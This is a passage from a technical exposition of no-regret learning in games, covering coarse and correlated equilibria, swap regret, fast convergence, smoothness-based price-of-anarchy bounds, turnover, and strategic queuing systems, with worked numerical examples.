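Suppose every agent's average regret after T rounds is at most ε, and the agents repeat their actions from one of those rounds, chosen uniformly at random. Each agent's expected cost is then its average cost over the T rounds. If one agent instead commits to action a before the round is chosen, while the others still repeat their actions from that round, its expected cost is the average cost of a over the same T rounds. By the definition of regret, committing to a lowers the agent's expected cost by at most ε.

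The record of joint play is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and ε goes to zero as average regret does. Agents with 10 actions each who use multiplicative weights can reach ε = 0.01 in about 11,500 rounds. They don't need to know each other's costs or even how many other agents there are.

Although the agents randomise independently within each round, their choices can be correlated over the whole record. In the earlier example of two agents and two identical links, the agents might swap links every round and never meet. Each would then wait one unit, compared with an average of one and a half if it stayed on one link. Each of the two ways to separate makes up half the record, a distribution that independent coin tosses can't reproduce. The record describes only average play, and the agents in this example never stop switching.

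### Correlated equilibrium and swap regret

Correlated equilibrium, due to Robert Aumann, is a stronger concept than coarse correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains the difference with a mediator who draws a joint action and privately recommends to each agent its part. In a correlated equilibrium, each agent wants to follow its recommendation after seeing it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent only has to prefer following the mediator to committing to one action before seeing the recommendation.

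For example, suppose the mediator tells two players of rock-paper-scissors to show the same hand, with each hand equally likely. Every game is a draw. A player who commits to rock also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the other player will show rock too, and can win with paper, so it isn't a correlated equilibrium.

The matching measure for a learner is swap regret. It compares the agent's cost with the best result from a fixed replacement rule φ, such as "whenever I chose A, choose B instead":

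Swap regret(T) = Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a) c_t(a) − min_φ Σ_t Σ_a p_t(a) c_t(φ(a)).

The driver in the table would have saved the most time by always doing the opposite, which would have taken 80 minutes. The driver's swap regret is therefore 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary regret of 40. Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, because "always choose A" is also a replacement rule.

The equilibrium sets are nested in the same way. Every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is a correlated equilibrium, because when agents choose independently, a recommendation to one agent gives no information about the other agents' actions. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

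*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) traces swap regret to Foster and Vohra's work on weather forecasting. If it rains on half the days for which a forecaster predicts a 30% chance, the forecaster would have done better to replace every "30%" with "50%". Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that agents without such regrets approach the set of correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) found a simple rule that leads agents to the same set. An agent usually repeats its last action, but switches to another with probability proportional to how much better it would have done by making that replacement throughout the past.

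Blum and Mansour (2007) showed how to turn any rule with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the rule for each action, and in each round the copy for action a proposes probabilities q_a. The agent then finds probabilities p that satisfy p = Σ_a p(a) q_a, so picking a copy according to p and then an action from its proposal is the same as picking an action according to p. It gives the copy for a the round's losses multiplied by p(a), so the copies' losses add up to the agent's own loss. For any replacement rule φ, the copy for a does nearly as well as if it had always chosen φ(a), so the agent does nearly as well as if it had played φ(a) whenever it played a. The agent's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets.

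Running d copies requires about d times as many rounds for the same accuracy. That is too many in a game such as poker, where an action is a complete plan for every situation and the number of plans is enormous. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) and Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, 2023) independently found a method that avoids this increase. The agent averages the choices of k copies of an ordinary rule that work at different speeds, from one that updates every round to one that updates only M times in total. If the ordinary rule has an average regret of ε after M rounds, the combination has an average swap regret of at most ε + 1/k after M^k rounds.

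The number of actions now matters only through M, which grows with ln d, but greater precision requires a larger exponent k. With 10³⁰ actions, the older method needs on the order of 10³² rounds to bring average swap regret down to 0.5, while the newer one, with k = 3, needs about 2 billion. To reach 0.1, the older method needs about 10³⁴ rounds and the newer one about 10⁶¹. Both papers prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If the number of rounds is far below d, the number must grow exponentially with some power of the desired precision.

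### Faster convergence among agents that use suitable rules

The √T bound holds even when an adversary chooses the costs. In a repeated game, an agent's expected costs change only when other agents change their strategies. If those agents change their strategies only slightly each round, the last round's costs are a good forecast of the next round's.

Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, proved that agents can learn faster by using this forecast. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights counts the latest costs twice, the second time as a prediction. Its regret is at most

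(ln d)/η + η × (squared changes in the agent's costs) − (1/4η) × (squared changes in its own strategy),

where the changes are added up over all rounds. One agent's movement is what changes the others' costs. When all n agents use a step size of 1/(2(n − 1)), the negative terms cancel the positive ones in the sum over agents. For two agents with 10 actions each, the sum of their regrets therefore never exceeds about 9.2, however long they play.

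But one agent's regret could be 1,000 if the other's were −991. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved a bound of order T^(1/4) on each agent's own regret. With step size η, strategies move by at most about 2η per round, so the bound has one term proportional to 1/η and another proportional to η³T. Setting η proportional to T^(−1/4) balances the two terms.

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) lowered the bound to the order of log⁴ T for the same rule. They showed that costs change slowly, that the changes themselves change slowly, and so on to higher orders. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Cautious Optimism*, reached log T by reducing an agent's step size whenever the agent is doing much better than any fixed action. This prevents one agent's very negative regret from offsetting another's positive regret.

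In August and September 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently removed the dependence on T by predicting costs from a longer history. For two agents with 10 actions each, Liu and colleagues' bound is more than a trillion times an unspecified constant, though they did not try to make the bound small. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) proved a bound of 96√n(2 + ln d) for a simpler rule, which is about 584 for the same two agents.

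The table compares how these bounds grow with T. It leaves out constants and factors that depend on the size of the game.

| Result | Growth of regret | At 10,000 rounds | At a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | √T | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | T^(1/4) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Daskalakis and colleagues | ln⁴ T | about 7,200 | about 583,000 |
| Soleymani and colleagues | ln T | 9 | 28 |
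| Soleymani and Piliouras | none | 1 | 1 |

A better growth rate may not help within a realistic number of rounds. Even without its constants, log⁴ T is larger than √T until about 200 billion rounds. For two agents with 10 actions each, the constant bound of 584 is lower than the ordinary bound of √(T ln d / 2) only after about 300,000 rounds.

A small change in the setting, such as adding a third agent, can also greatly affect regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved that a suitable fixed step size keeps regret bounded even for the plain optimistic rule, but the proof doesn't give the bound's size. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, showed that with two agents, a step size proportional to 1/d keeps regret to the order of d ln d, but with three agents and many actions, the same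 step size makes one agent's regret grow in proportion to T in some games. In their construction, two agents drive each other into a rapid cycle, and the third agent's predictions are always out of phase with it. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, avoided this problem by adapting the step size during play, and their bound grows with n and d at the same rate as Soleymani and Piliouras's.

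According to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2022 that swap regret can also grow slowly, with a bound of order n d^(5/2) log T.

All these fast rates require every agent to use a suitable rule. Some of the rules include a safeguard that keeps an agent's regret to the order of √T if the other agents behave differently.

### What agents can observe

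The fast rates also require each agent to learn, after every round, the exact expected cost of each action given the other agents' probabilities, but a driver sees at most the traffic that actually occurred. If another agent's coin tosses determine which action has the lower cost, then regret measured on actual outcomes grows like √T under any learning rule, as in the earlier coin example.

Often an agent sees only the cost of the action it took, as in the Bonn sessions where students learned only their own travel time. This is called bandit feedback, after slot machines. Multiplicative weights can still work if the agent estimates the missing costs. It divides the cost it observed by the probability of choosing that action, and sets the estimates for the other actions to zero. These estimates are right on average but noisy. For costs fixed in advance, the standard version of this method,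 Exp3, has an expected regret of at most √(2Td ln d). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 679, compared with 107 under full feedback. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at least in proportion to the number of actions under bandit feedback, but only with the logarithm of that number under full feedback.

### Coarse correlated equilibria made of dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other action leaves the agent better off whatever the other agents do. Low regret doesn't guarantee that learning agents will stop playing such actions. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) showed in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its probability on strictly dominated actions.

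We can see how by changing the example of the two agents who swap links every round. Suppose each agent can also make a detour that takes a quarter of a unit before using a link. Making the detour is strictly dominated by using the same link without it. If both agents always make the detour and keep swapping links, each trip takes 1.25 units. Committing to one link without the detour would take 1.5 on average, because the other agent would be on that link half the time. Neither agent has regret in the ordinary sense, so the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both agents do have swap regret, because using the same links without the detour would save each of them a quarter of a unit every round. For the same reason, no correlated equilibrium puts weight on a strictly dominated action.

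This game is also a congestion game with affine costs, so it is a smooth game, and bounds on social cost in smooth games extend to every coarse correlated equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that in some smooth games, agents can play strictly dominated actions in every round while their average regret falls as fast as 1/T. The result still holds when costs change slightly, and in the example it holds for any detour shorter than half a unit.

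However, the theorem lets an adversary choose the learning rules. In the example, each agent could follow the wasteful pattern until its costs differ from those the pattern would produce, then switch permanently to multiplicative weights. That rule has low regret against any opponent, but probably nobody would design it except to prove this point. If the agents use multiplicative weights from the start, the weight of a link with the detour shrinks every round relative to the same link without it, so they eventually stop making detours. Ruling out this outcome therefore requires knowing more than that the agents have low regret, for example that they use multiplicative weights from the start.

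## Smoothness: extending equilibrium bounds to agents that only have low regret

Agents with low regret can still play strictly dominated actions, but in many games low regret limits how much the group loses. Roughgarden identified a condition on games, called smoothness, under which a price-of-anarchy bound for pure equilibria also holds for the average cost of agents with low regret.

Let s be the agents' current state and s* the state with the lowest social cost. Suppose agent i alone switches to its action in s*, while the others stay as they are in s, and write C_i(s*_i, s_−i) for its cost after the switch. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every state s,

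Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s),

where C is the social cost, λ is positive and μ is less than 1. When the social cost is far above the optimum, the right-hand side is smaller than C(s). At least one agent could then lower its own cost by switching to its part in the optimal state.

If s is a pure equilibrium, a bound follows in three lines:

C(s) = Σ_i C_i(s)

≤ Σ_i C_i(s*_i, s_−i)

≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

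The first line is the definition of social cost, the second holds because no agent can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy, and the third is smoothness. Moving μC(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*). The proof of the 4/3 bound for nonatomic routing has the same form, with λ = 1 and μ = ¼.

### Replacing equilibrium with low regret

Only the second line of the proof needs an equilibrium, and it compares each agent's cost with a single alternative, s*_i. This alternative stays the same in every round, so it is one of the fixed actions that regret uses as a benchmark. If agent i has an average regret of R_i over T rounds, its average cost is at most R_i more than it would have paid by always playing s*_i. Smoothness holds in every state, so we can average the inequality over whatever states the agents passed through:

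average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × optimum + (R_1 + … + R_n)/(1 − μ).

Suppose 100 commuters each choose among 10 routes with affine delays. No trip takes more than 60 minutes, and the best plan averages 20 minutes per trip. Affine congestion games are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, as shown below, so the average trip takes at most 2.5 × 20 = 50 minutes plus 1.5 times the average regret. The table assumes everyone uses multiplicative weights with the step size tuned to the number of rounds.

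| Rounds | Regret per agent (minutes) | Bound on the average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 59.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 53.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 51.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 50.1 |

After 100 rounds the guarantee is almost useless, because no trip can exceed 60 minutes. At one trip a day, 10,000 rounds take 27 years, though software agents could play them much faster. The figures would be the same for a million commuters, because the regret term is an average over agents.

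In 2008, Blum, Hajiaghayi, Ligett and Roth had already bounded how much worse low-regret play can be than the optimal outcome, and called the worst-case ratio between the two the "price of total anarchy". They did this for several kinds of games by adapting existing equilibrium proofs. Roughgarden's theorem makes this adaptation unnecessary when the original proof is a smoothness argument, as many published ones are.

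### The 5/2 bound for affine congestion games

Take a resource with cost ax + b, and suppose z agents use it now and y agents use it in the optimal state. If one of those y agents switches to its optimal action alone, it finds at most z + 1 users on the resource, including itself. The y agents' costs there, each calculated for a separate switch, therefore add up to at most y(a(z + 1) + b). The resource contributes az² + bz to the current social cost and ay² + by to the optimal one. To connect these quantities, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used the inequality

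y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

which holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero up. If y = 0, the left side is zero. If y = 1, the inequality rearranges to (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which fails only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. If y is 2 or more, the right side exceeds the left by at least (11/12)y² − y, which is positive.

Now multiply the inequality by a. Since b isn't negative, by is at most (5/3)by + (1/3)bz, and adding this gives

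y(a(z + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3)(ay² + by) + (1/3)(az² + bz).

Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

A game with three agents reaches this bound. It has six resources, u1, u2, u3, v1, v2 and v3, and each resource costs each of its users an amount equal to its number of users. Agent 1 chooses between the short set {u1, v1} and the long set {u2, v2, v3}, agent 2 between {u2, v2} and {u3, v3, v1}, and agent 3 between {u3, v3} and {u1, v1, v2}. If all three take their short sets, each has a cost of 2, which is optimal. If all take their long sets, each u has one user and each v has two, so each agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. An agent that switched to its short set would become the second user of a u and the third user of a v, so its cost would still be 5. The long sets are therefore an equilibrium with 5/2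 times the optimal cost.

Roughgarden proved that in congestion games, the best bound that smoothness can prove equals the highest ratio that pure equilibria can approach. This holds for every set of allowed cost functions, provided costs are never negative and never fall with more users. Replacing equilibrium with low regret therefore doesn't make the worst case for each such class of games any worse.

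The type of equilibrium can still make a difference in a particular game. Two agents on two identical links are at the optimum in every pure equilibrium, but their expected cost is 1.5 times as high if they each choose a link by tossing a coin. In nonatomic congestion games there is no such gap, because all coarse correlated equilibria have the same cost. That helps only if regret goes to zero, which can fail to happen with the large fixed step sizes covered in a later section.

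The bound also weakens gradually as agents pass up larger reductions in their own cost. Suppose each agent's cost is at most 1 + ε times what it would be if that agent alone switched. For affine congestion games, the constants 5/3 and 1/3 then give a bound of 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), which is about 2.9 when agents ignore possible reductions of up to 9% (ε = 0.1). These constants give no bound once ε reaches 2, although other constants do. The warned GPT agents in the 50-agent road game exceeded that limit, since those on the crowded road had 3.6 times the cost they would have had by switching alone (ε = 2.6).

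### A guarantee of half the welfare

For games with payoffs, the smoothness inequality is reversed. Consider each agent's payoff when it alone switches from outcome s to its action in the optimal outcome s*. These payoffs must add up to at least λW(s*) − μW(s), where W is welfare. Welfare is then at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum, both at equilibrium and when agents have low regret.

Vetta's valid utility games satisfy this with λ = μ = 1, so the guaranteed fraction is one half. In these games, each agent picks a set of elements, such as sites to watch, and welfare depends only on which elements at least one agent has picked. Welfare has diminishing returns, so an element adds less when more others are already picked. Each agent's payoff must be at least its marginal contribution to welfare, and the payoffs can't add up to more than the welfare. The one-half guarantee also requires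 that extra elements never reduce welfare.

If we add the agents' optimal picks to everything they currently pick, one agent at a time, welfare rises by at least W(s*) − W(s) in total, because the final collection includes the whole optimal state. An agent that switched alone would add its optimal picks to a smaller collection, the other agents' current picks. Because of diminishing returns, its marginal contribution would be at least as large as the welfare increase at its turn in the sequence. The payoffs from separate switches therefore add up to at least W(s*) − W(s).

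Suppose 100 drones each choose one of 100 sites to watch. One site is worth 100, the other 99 are worth 1 each, and drones at the same site split its value equally. If all of them watch the most valuable site, each receives 1 and none can gain by leaving. Welfare is then 100 out of a possible 199, just over half.

This guarantee depends on low regret. Roughgarden reports that Mirrokni and Vetta found valid utility games in which k agents who take turns playing best responses to the current state only visit states with 1/k of the optimal welfare. With 100 agents, that is 1% of the optimum, while agents with low regret would average about half or more.

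Part of the guarantee holds even if some agents behave arbitrarily. If 20 of 100 drones malfunction, welfare at an equilibrium of the other 80 is still at least half of what those 80 could achieve alone. Blum and colleagues proved this, and it also follows from smoothness. In congestion games, the corresponding bound includes a term that depends on what the arbitrary agents do, because they can crowd resources that others need.

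### Games and bounds beyond smoothness

Some games have good equilibria without being smooth. In network formation games, each agent pays for links to others and has an infinite cost if the network is disconnected. Suppose one agent pays for links to everyone, while in the optimal state another agent does. If the first agent switches to its part in the optimal state, it drops all its links and nobody replaces them, so the network is disconnected. The left side of the smoothness condition is then infinite, and no finite λ and μ satisfy it. Researchers have still bounded the pure equilibria of many such games by considering switches that depend on the links other agents have built. Low regret doesn't limit an agent's cost relative to these switches, because it only compares the agent's cost with that of fixed actions.

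A smoothness argument can't prove the pure-equilibrium bound of 4/3 for affine congestion games on parallel links either. Such a proof would extend the bound to mixed equilibria, but the two agents who toss coins are at a mixed equilibrium with a ratio of 3/2.

Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, determined exactly which behaviour a smoothness bound covers. They measured each agent's regret relative to its own action in the optimal state. The best smoothness bound equals the worst expected cost among all distributions over joint actions for which these regrets sum to zero or less. One agent can therefore have a large regret if other agents' regrets are negative enough to offset it. Because only the sum is constrained, the cap that Syrgkanis and colleagues proved on the sum of regrets is useful for bounding the group's cost.

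Covering this extra behaviour can also make the bound too high for agents who all have low regret. In an example from Nadav and Roughgarden, two jobs of sizes 2 and 1 each choose one of two machines, and the best smoothness bound is 16/9 (about 1.78). Weighting each agent's regret separately in the proof lowers the bound to 49/30 (about 1.63), and in other games the difference can be arbitrarily large. This refinement doesn't help if all agents have the same actions and don't differ in any way that affects costs.

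Some learning rules can guarantee more welfare than the smoothness bound, which covers every low-regret rule. Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, proved this for clairvoyant gradient descent, under which average play still approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. They also showed that in games where the smoothness guarantee approaches full welfare quickly enough as the number of agents grows, agents using certain optimistic rules reach states where almost all of them are close to a best response.

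### Do learning agents reach the worst case?

In July 2026, Piliouras and three colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, which raises several objections to such bounds. One is that natural learning moves away from the equilibria that make the 5/2 bound tight.

In the three-agent game, if agents 2 and 3 take their short sets with probabilities q2 and q3, agent 1's long set costs 2(q2 + q3) more than its short set. The two cost the same only if both other agents are certain to take their long sets. Agents who use multiplicative weights and start with any positive probability on their short sets will therefore shift towards them and end at the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues proved that the worst equilibria in the standard affine examples are unstable in this sense, and they expect the same of the examples for other cost functions.

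But an unstable outcome can still last a long time. Suppose each agent observes its expected costs, divides them by 6 to put them between 0 and 1, and uses a step size of 0.1. If each agent starts with a 1% chance of taking its short set, that chance takes about 1,500 rounds to reach 50%. From 0.1%, it takes about 15,000 rounds, and each agent's cost is about 5 in most of those rounds.

A small change can also make the bad equilibrium stable. If each short set also has a fixed cost of 0.1, the long set is better whenever q2 + q3 is below 5%. Three agents who each start more than 97.5% likely to take their long sets will then settle on those sets, and their cost will be 5/2.1, or about 2.4, times the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues reply that very few starting points lead to such an equilibrium. That is a good reason to expect better results when agents start at random, but a weaker one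 when they start with a shared habit.

Some low-regret rules can stay at the bad equilibrium. For example, three agents could keep taking their long sets forever, at a cost of 5 each per round, if they used a contrived rule like the one in the detour example, which follows a fixed pattern as long as costs match it. So 5/2 is the correct worst case for low-regret agents in general, but it is pessimistic for agents known to use multiplicative weights from a typical start.

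### Safety levels

A state can also satisfy the 5/2 bound while every agent does worse than it could have guaranteed for itself. An agent's safety level is the lowest expected delay it can guarantee whatever the others do. Suppose 100 agents choose between two identical links whose delay equals the number of users. An agent that picks a link at random expects to share it with half of the other 99, so its safety level is 50.5. If all 100 agents choose the same link, each has a delay of 100. This is twice the optimum of 50 each, so the state satisfies the bound.

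This example shows that the ratio is a weak standard, but the agents in it don't have low regret. An agent that stayed on the crowded link every round would have a regret of 99 per round, because its cost on the other link would have been 1. More generally, an agent's average cost can't exceed its safety level by more than its average regret, since the best fixed action does at least as well as the safe random choice.

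Here the safety level gives a much better guarantee than smoothness. If agents' regret goes to zero, their average loss is at most about 50.5 units each, which is 1% above the optimum, whereas the smoothness bound allows up to 150% above it. With two agents, the same argument gives a bound of 1.5 units each, when the optimum is 1. Piliouras and colleagues note that independent random choice gives the agents exactly their safety level, so they gain nothing from their shared interest in avoiding each other.

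### Costs with a negative intercept

The most practical objection concerns the fixed part b of an affine cost. The proof of the 5/2 bound requires b to be zero or more, but b can be negative even when the cost is positive for any number of tasks from one up. For example, if the first task on a machine takes 1 second and each further task adds 2 seconds, one for setting up and one for the work, then the cost with x tasks is 2x − 1, so b is −1. Curves fitted to measured delays often have negative coefficients too.

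Piliouras and colleagues proved that no finite bound holds for all affine costs that are positive and increasing for one or more users. Suppose two agents choose between two identical links that take 1 second with one user and 100 seconds with two, a cost of 99x − 98 for x users. They can take different links and wait 1 second each. But choosing by coin toss is also an equilibrium, and then each expects to wait 50.5 seconds. Replacing 100 with larger numbers increases the ratio between these two waits without limit. Another of their examples has two pure equilibria whose costs can differ by any factor.

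The loss of a universal bound doesn't leave every such game without one. Roughgarden's method works for any costs that are positive and never fall with more users. For 2x − 1, it gives λ = 2.6 and μ = 0.4, and hence a bound of 13/3, or about 4.3. More generally, suppose that a second user multiplies the cost of any resource by at most k, where k is at least 2. For affine costs, the same calculation gives a worst-case ratio of

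2k − 2 + 1/k.

The bound is 2.5 for k = 2, about 18 for k = 10 and about 198 for k = 100. The usual assumption that affine costs have non-negative intercepts is the case k = 2, because an intercept is non-negative exactly when a second user at most doubles the cost. Anyone who wants to apply the 5/2 bound to a real system can check this condition by measuring each resource's cost with one user and with two.

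A deeper difficulty is that the ratio depends on what the costs include. Suppose the two agents on the links must also walk for 100 seconds whichever link they choose. This doesn't affect which link is better, so they behave as before. But the optimum is now 101 seconds and the coin-tossing equilibrium is 150.5, so the ratio falls from 50.5 to about 1.5, although tossing coins still adds 49.5 seconds to each agent's time.

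Averaging over random starting points doesn't remove this dependence. In one of Piliouras and colleagues' games, two agents each have a cost of 1 at one equilibrium, 2 at another, and 3 in any other state. Under a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, about 26% of starting points lead to the worse equilibrium, so the average cost is 1.26 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost leaves the agents' behaviour and the 26% unchanged, but raises the ratio of average cost to optimum to about 27.

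## Populations that change and rounds that affect one another

The smoothness bound compares each agent's costs with the costs of one fixed action, the agent's part in the optimal state. When new agents arrive, the optimal state changes, so a single action may no longer be a useful comparison.

### Agents that come and go

Suppose an agent chooses between two roads for 1,000 rounds. For the first 500, road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 40. Then newcomers replace some of the other drivers, and the two times swap. Each road averages 30 minutes over the whole period, so an agent that always takes A has no regret, even though A takes twice as long as B throughout the second half. An agent using multiplicative weights does little better, because its weights depend on total travel times since the start. Road A's total stays below road B's until the final round, so the agent keeps taking A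 for most of the second half.

Adaptive regret compares the agent's loss in every interval of rounds with the loss of the best single action for that interval. In the example, the agent that always takes A has an adaptive regret of 20 minutes per round over the second half. Some variants of multiplicative weights rely less on the distant past and keep regret over any interval of L rounds to the order of √L, up to a logarithmic factor.

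*Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies agents with low adaptive regret. After each round, a newcomer replaces each agent with probability p. An adversary may choose the newcomer's costs and available actions, and nobody tells the other agents about the change.

The proof compares the agents with a benchmark, a sequence of states that may change over time. If an agent's part in the benchmark changes K times, the rounds divide into K + 1 intervals, and adaptive regret limits the agent's loss in each. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, smoothness then gives

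average social cost ≤ αλ/(1 − μ) × average optimum + n/(1 − μ) × C√((k + 1) ln(dT)/T).

Here the benchmark's cost is at most α times the optimum, k is the expected number of changes per agent, d is the number of actions, and C is a constant below 2. For the 100 commuters in the earlier example, low regret guaranteed an average trip of at most about 50 minutes. If each commuter's part in an optimal benchmark changes once every 10,000 rounds, turnover raises that limit by at most about 7 minutes over a million rounds.

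The benchmark therefore has to change slowly, but the exact optimum may change abruptly. Suppose 100 drivers want to park in a row of 100 spaces. One driver can use only space 1. Each of the others can use either of two neighbouring spaces, the first 1 or 2, the next 2 or 3, and so on up to 99 or 100. Everyone can park if these 99 drivers each take their higher-numbered space. If a newcomer who can use only space 100 replaces the first driver, all 99 must move for everyone to park. If the newcomer is left without a space, 99 of the 100 drivers are still parked and nobody has to move.

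A slightly worse benchmark can thus be far more stable. It appears only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it during play. For congestion games, Lykouris and colleagues obtained such a benchmark from differential privacy, a technique for using a database while revealing almost nothing about any one person in it. When a routing algorithm is private, the routes it gives other drivers hardly depend on one driver's data, so replacing that driver rarely changes them.

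If everyone heard about each arrival and restarted their learning, p could be at most on the order of ε²/n to keep the loss to a fraction ε of the optimum. For congestion games with affine costs, Lykouris and colleagues' limit on p shrinks only with powers of the logarithm of n, so in a large enough population many agents can change in every round. Below that limit, the average social cost is at most 5/2 × (1 + η) times the optimum, where η is the extra loss allowed. But the limit also falls with the tenth power of the number of resources. With 10 resources and η = 10%, it is below 10⁻¹⁹, so the theorem is much more informative about how tolerance for turnover grows with the population than about how much turnover a real road network could take.

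In auctions where each bidder wants one item, the limit doesn't depend on the number of bidders, and depends on the number of items only through a logarithm. The guarantee is weaker, at about a quarter of the optimal welfare, because smoothness loses a factor of two and the stable benchmark, which assigns the highest-value matches first, can lose another.

### Faster guarantees from low approximate regret

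Agents can tolerate more turnover if the guarantee allows a slightly larger multiple of the optimum. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, say that an agent has low approximate regret if

(1 − ε) × its total cost ≤ total cost of any fixed action + A/ε,

where A grows at most slowly with the number of rounds. Multiplicative weights has this property with A = ln d. The earlier regret proof allowed for an error of η²/8 in every round, whatever the costs. One can replace this error with η²/2 times the agent's expected cost, which is smaller when costs are low. The total error then grows with what the agent pays instead of with the number of rounds.

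In a smooth game, the average social cost is then at most

λ/(1 − μ − ε) × optimum + nA/((1 − μ − ε)εT).

The second term falls as 1/T instead of 1/√T, but only for a fixed ε. The faster rate helps when typical costs are far below the maximum. Suppose data packets choose among 10 routes with affine delays, no delay exceeds a second, and the best plan averages 10 milliseconds. The ordinary regret bound guarantees an average of 30 milliseconds after about 104,000 rounds, while the new bound guarantees it after about 25,000. For the commuters, whose best plan averages a third of the maximum trip, the new bound is no improvement.

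Agents need less feedback here than for the fast rates discussed earlier. An agent only has to see the loss each action would have given it against what the others actually did. Foster and colleagues also give a rule for agents that see only the loss from the action they took, for which A is about d ln(T/d).

To handle turnover, an agent can mix a tiny amount of equal probability into its weights every round, which prevents any action from falling too far behind to recover quickly. Leaving out constants, this raises the tolerated turnover from

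ε²γ²/(κ ln(dT)) to ε²γ/(κ ln(dT)),

where γ is a lower bound on the average cost per agent, as a fraction of the maximum, and κ is the expected number of agents whose part in the benchmark changes when one newcomer arrives. If γ is 1%, the population can turn over 100 times as fast.

### Queues that carry over from round to round

Even if the agents stay the same, their actions can change the game they play next. *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) models this with queues that compete for servers. In each round, a packet arrives at each queue with some fixed probability, and every queue that holds packets sends its oldest one to a server of its choice. Each server tries to process the oldest packet it receives and succeeds with a fixed probability. All unprocessed packets return to their queues and must be sent again in later rounds.

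Suppose two queues each receive 0.51 packets per round on average. One server always succeeds, and the other succeeds 49% of the time. If both queues always use the fast server, each clears about 0.5 packets per round. Neither has any regret, since always using the slow server would have cleared 0.49. Together they clear 1 packet per round out of a possible 1.49, or 67%, which is more than the half that smoothness guarantees for a single round. But 1.02 packets arrive per round, so the backlog keeps growing by about 2 packets every 100 rounds. A price-of-anarchy bound compares how many packets are cleared with how many could have been, but stability also depends on how many arrive.

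Gaitonde and Tardos proved that expected queue lengths stay bounded for all time if a central scheduler could handle more than twice the arrivals and every queue reliably has low regret over long enough periods. The reason lies in how packets above a certain age are cleared. A server that usually receives these old packets spends its capacity on them. If a server often receives none, any queue that still holds old packets could have sent them there and had priority, so low regret implies that the queue cleared about as many elsewhere as it could have there. In the worst case, old packets leave at about half the rate the best servers could sustain, and doubling the capacity makes up for this.

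No smaller factor is enough. Suppose 100 queues each receive an average of 0.0101 packets per round, one server always succeeds, and each of 99 other servers succeeds 0.99% of the time. If every queue uses the fast server, each clears an average of 0.01 packets per round, slightly more than the 0.0099 it could clear by switching to another server. The backlog grows because an average of 1.01 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves, although the servers together could have processed 1.98.

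The priority for older packets is essential. If servers pick packets at random, queues with few arrivals can crowd the best servers and keep a busy queue from clearing its backlog. In some systems with n queues, even spare capacity proportional to n^(1/3) doesn't prevent this.

Patient queues need less spare capacity. In the two-queue example, if one queue sends 5% of its packets to the slow server, the two queues clear about 1.025 packets per round, enough to keep up with arrivals. The first queue has regret, because each of those packets would have had a slightly better chance at the fast server. But the other queue clears its packets sooner, so the first queue's packets are more often the oldest when they reach the fast server. The regret calculation leaves out this benefit because it treats the packets' ages as fixed.

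*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) studies queues that each choose fixed probabilities of sending a packet to each server, to minimise their own long-run growth. In every Nash equilibrium, all queues are stable if the servers have e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity that a central scheduler would need. The worst case arises when many identical queues choose at random among equally many identical servers. About 1/e of the servers, or 37%, then receive no packet in a given round, so the queues use only about 63% of the capacity.

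This result assumes the queues have already reached an equilibrium and doesn't provide a learning rule that gets them there. Gaitonde and Tardos observed that standard low-regret rules such as Exp3 seem to behave like the impatient queues.

### Markov games

A Markov game is a general model of play in which actions affect later rounds. At each step the game is in some state, and the agents' actions in that state determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's strategy, called a policy, is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and perhaps the number of steps played, while a general policy may use the whole history.

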